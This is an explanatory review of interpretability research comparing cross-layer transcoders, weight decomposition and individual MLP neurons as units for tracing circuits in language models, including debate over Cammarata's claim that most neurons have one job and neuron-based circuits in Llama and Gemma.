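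One of the researchers welcomed the idea but replied that giving the right output on new inputs isn't the same as being faithful. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. The reader answered that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. This seems reasonable for someone who wants to predict a model's answers, but someone who wants to know whether a model works through a problem or recalls the answer also needs to know the steps.

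Another reader objected that the licence case might only show that this CLT had missed one feature. The researcher replied that this was the point, because the sparsity penalty encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers. That is plausible, but one case can't show that it happens systematically. The researchers said they were working on more cases.

If a CLT lacks a latent and its reconstruction gets worse, the graph has a larger error node, so researchers can see that something is missing. In the XOR network, the CLT lacked a feature yet had no error, and the graph connected the inputs directly to the answer. A high replacement score therefore can't rule out a shortcut, and may even result from one, because shorter paths tend to score higher.

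### Changing the training

Lange and colleagues thought the most promising change was to measure the norm of each layer's decoder separately and add the norms, so that four decoders of norm 1 would count as 4 instead of 2. They had not tried it, but a reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active latents were distributed across layers. The decoder norms also varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

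The tanh may explain why the change had so little effect. In the earlier example, summing the norms raises the penalty for one latent with four decoders only from tanh(2) = 0.96 to tanh(4) = 0.999, still far below the 3.05 for four separate latents. The change would matter more for weakly active latents or with a smaller constant, because tanh is nearly linear near zero.

Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would need much less memory. The limit would prevent the longest shortcuts, but a CLT could still skip steps within the five layers. Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising large differences in the number of active latents between layers, though this could force a layer that does little to use latents it doesn't need.

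Olah proposes comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the original network's. On the repeated example, each output of the absolute-value network depends only on its own input, but the memorising latent makes each output depend on all three inputs. One can penalise this difference during training without computing either Jacobian in full, by multiplying both by random vectors and comparing the results. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising latent, although some other latents were still slightly wrong.

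Olah doesn't expect the Jacobians of a real MLP and a good transcoder to match perfectly. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other features, the MLP's Jacobian will include traces of those features, which a transcoder need not copy. But the match in existing transcoders is poor. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and its per-layer transcoder.

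The same study looked at open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The less a latent's encoder vector resembled that of any neuron in the layer it reads from, the more of its decoder length went to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are unfaithful. But a latent that correctly merged the work of several layers might not resemble any single neuron either, so the correlation doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

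A more radical approach is to split up the model's own weights instead of training a substitute for its MLPs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) break each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and learn which pieces matter on each input. Training requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the pieces that don't matter is partly or fully removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, so it can't skip intermediate layers as a CLT latent can.

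Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. When they used it to replace all four MLPs, the model's loss rose less than with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders of similar sparsity. This comparison favoured their method because it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reconstruct each layer. When the objectives matched, their method no longer had a clear advantage, although the transcoders did well mainly on the objective used to train them. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit worked as intended. This tests whether they understood that part of the model better than a comparison of losses does, but so far it is a proof of concept on a very small model.

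## Whether learned features are needed or neurons suffice

Circuits can be built from the neurons in a model's own MLPs instead of the latents of a trained substitute, which may work differently from the model. A circuit made of neurons has no reconstruction error, and there is no second network that could take a shortcut. Researchers turned to learned latents because neurons seemed uninterpretable and too numerous. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten illustrates the first problem with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". No neuron means anything alone, but a dictionary could have a latent for each pair. Marks and colleagues' work on Pythia-70M seemed to show the second problem, since circuits made of neurons needed far more units than circuits made of latents.

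In 2026, researchers challenged both parts of this case.

### The claim that most neurons have one job

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, had described an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts as a mixture of unrelated things. He now argues that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face shares with a car seen at an angle. Pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, and round shapes inhibit it. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

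His main claim is about language models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length, gives the estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model:

| Share of neuron poles | Cammarata's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

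A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron. Both sides matter because most current language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream:

$$h_k(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_k\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_k\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can either add its output vector to the stream or subtract it, and may do each on quite different kinds of text. A neuron with one meaning at each pole would count as two clean poles, although the neuron itself has two meanings. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in about 81% of neurons.

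According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata thinks earlier researchers, himself included, saw arbitrary mixtures because their tools were primitive, their architectures were bad, and their models were too small to learn well. They also expected neurons to correspond to human nouns, such as "car". Cammarata now thinks of a neuron as controlling what passes through part of the network, which fits the formula above, where one factor gates the other.

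He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated things in the same neuron. Some apparent mixtures are also a single pattern. Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", on web addresses encoded in base64, and on some Bengali. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded, and so did the Bengali when translated.

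### What the 90% measures

Much of the excitement came from comparing 90% with 1.7%, the share of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. Mowshowitz points out that the two figures aren't comparable. They come from different models, and the 90% is a share of poles, not neurons.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points. But the tools and the standard for a successful interpretation may both have changed since 2023, so it's hard to tell how much of the rise comes from better explanations rather than a more generous standard.

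Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the main 2024 paper on transcoders, thinks the standard is too generous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. People can disagree about the "do it yourself" neuron because its history connects its three patterns, but someone who sees it fire on a new text still has to work out which pattern is present. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead divides the texts that strongly activate a polysemantic neuron into groups and describes each group separately. It might give this neuron three descriptions, where Cammarata counts one main function with offshoots.

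A common theme is also easy to find after looking at a neuron's top examples, so a better test is whether the theme predicts what else activates the neuron. The V-shape description passes this test fairly well, since the neuron fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The useful measure for the whole audit would be how well its descriptions predict activations on new text, including the weak activations that top examples don't show. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and IBTimes UK reported in October that a technical companion paper was still to come.

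Nanda's other objection would apply even if the 90% were exactly right. Understanding part of what a neuron does may not be enough, because the neuron may play a different role in combination with others. Suppose one neuron detects pointed ears and another detects fur. Both are easy to interpret. But if later layers respond only when both fire, the model's "cat" feature is a pattern across the two neurons, and examining neurons one at a time would miss it. The objection leaves open how many neurons it takes to explain a behaviour.

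### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this on current models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. The baseline was usually the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, not the hidden neurons inside the MLP.

A circuit made of hidden neurons can be much smaller than one made of output coordinates. If only one hidden neuron is active and it writes (1, −2, 2) to the residual stream, a circuit of hidden neurons needs one unit to include this, while a circuit of output coordinates needs three. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron can write to all 4,096 output coordinates. Hidden neurons are also more natural units because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, whereas nothing in the architecture favours one set of output axes over another.

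Arora and colleagues used the same subject-verb agreement tasks as Marks and colleagues, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. They tested circuits the same way, by replacing the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its average. They then did the reverse, removing the circuit to check that the model's preference for the correct verb form disappeared. For comparison, they ran the same tests on existing SAEs with eight times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions.

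With integrated gradients, the attribution method from the earlier work, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Switching to RelP, a method that needs one backward pass instead of ten, closed the rest of the gap. RelP fixes the attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of the SiLU function at their values on the current input, then multiplies each unit's change in activation between the two sentences by its slope in this simplified model.

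A gated neuron's activation is the product of two factors, and the gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor. Multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results therefore counts the activation twice. If the factors are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but the sum is 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP also corrects for this by halving the gradient at each such multiplication, which keeps the total credit constant from layer to layer.

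With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. RelP improved results only slightly for SAEs on MLP outputs and not at all for SAEs on the residual stream. Part of the SAEs' earlier advantage therefore came from an attribution method that worked badly on neurons. The evaluation also favoured the SAEs, because their circuits could include error nodes. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons also came close to SAEs, and quadrupling the width of the 2B model's SAEs made little difference.

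When the researchers found circuits from single sentences instead of contrasting pairs, the circuits needed were considerably smaller with neurons than with the alternatives. This is useful in practice because many behaviours have no obvious contrasting prompt.

However, 200 neurons don't fully explain agreement, because the test replaced only MLP neurons. Attention, which has to carry the subject's number to the verb, still worked normally. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to keep just over 80% of the performance. The result therefore shows that circuits can have few neurons, but not that they have few connections. The researchers compared ways of scoring these edges but didn't compare the edges with those between SAE latents.

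### Dallas without a Dallas neuron

Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On this question, 257 neurons had attribution scores above a threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another project had generated automatically, and sorted them into six groups:

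| Group | Neurons | Some of the descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases that include "capital" |
| Say "Austin" | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

These match the groups that Anthropic's researchers found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. When Arora and colleagues strengthened or suppressed each group, the model's top answer changed for all but the "state" group. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent role across the 50 questions in the dataset. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

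The experiment shows that neurons can reveal an intermediate step without any extra training. But each label describes a group of neurons whose members individually have only related meanings. Neither neuron in the Dallas group is specific to Dallas, and one in the "Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". A learned dictionary might represent Dallas with a single latent. The researchers also left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the diagram, and they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

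### Transcoder latents that match neurons

If neurons were poor units, we would expect transcoders to learn quite different ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested this on 13 open transcoders by looking for latents whose encoder vector and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In late layers, these latents accounted for more than half of all latent activations. They also recurred across separate training runs and accounted for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model.

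A similarity of 0.7 is very high for vectors with thousands of dimensions, though it leaves about half of a vector's squared length unexplained. Transcoder training doesn't specifically reward copying neurons, so the similarity is good evidence that many neurons are useful units. It also weakens the case for transcoders in late layers, where much of the dictionary approximates neurons that researchers could have used directly.

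The remaining latents are still useful. Transcoders recovered fine-grained concepts better than pruned neurons did, and the study calls for better ways to attribute structure that the model uses but that doesn't match single neurons.

### Choosing between them

Neurons share the main advantage that transcoders have over SAEs. Each neuron reads from the residual stream and writes to it with fixed vectors, so two neurons in different layers have a virtual weight that is the same on every input. (In a gated MLP, the later neuron has two input vectors and therefore two virtual weights, whose effects multiply.) These weights come from the model, not from an approximation of it like the virtual weights between transcoder latents. Researchers also don't have to train anything extra to use neurons, and they can follow the same neurons through a model's training without fitting a new dictionary at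 each stage.

The main drawback of using neurons is that it takes more units. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, recovering the same performance took many more neurons than transcoder latents. A long list of neurons can be grouped afterwards, as ADAG does, but grouping adds a step that can go wrong.

Neurons also cover only the MLPs. The residual stream has no preferred axes, and attention heads have no comparable neurons. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire CTO Dan Balsam describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention.

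A fair test would compare neurons, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and tasks. Gemma 2 2B would suit this, because open transcoders of both kinds exist for it and Arora and colleagues have already compared its neurons with SAEs. The tasks could be subject-verb agreement and the questions about state capitals. Each method would use the same attribution rules, leave attention intact, and exclude error nodes. Researchers would measure how many units and edges each circuit needs to reach a given level of performance.

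Comparing latents with neurons would require measuring both the size of their circuits and how well those circuits predict the effect, on new prompts, of changing an intermediate step in the original model. Size isn't enough because a cross-layer transcoder can produce a small circuit by skipping steps. If latents predicted equally well with far fewer units, they would be worth their reconstruction error. There would be little reason to train a dictionary for the MLPs if neurons predicted better at a similar size. *Sparse Transformer* can't resolve this question, even though its true units are known, because its designers made those units neurons.

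Repeating the experiment on the classifier that confused profession with gender would also test readability. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, Marks and colleagues could correct the classifier by hand using latents but not using neurons. If Cammarata is right about modern models, the same experiment should work with neurons in Qwen3-32B, and people should be able to choose which neurons to remove by reading only their descriptions.
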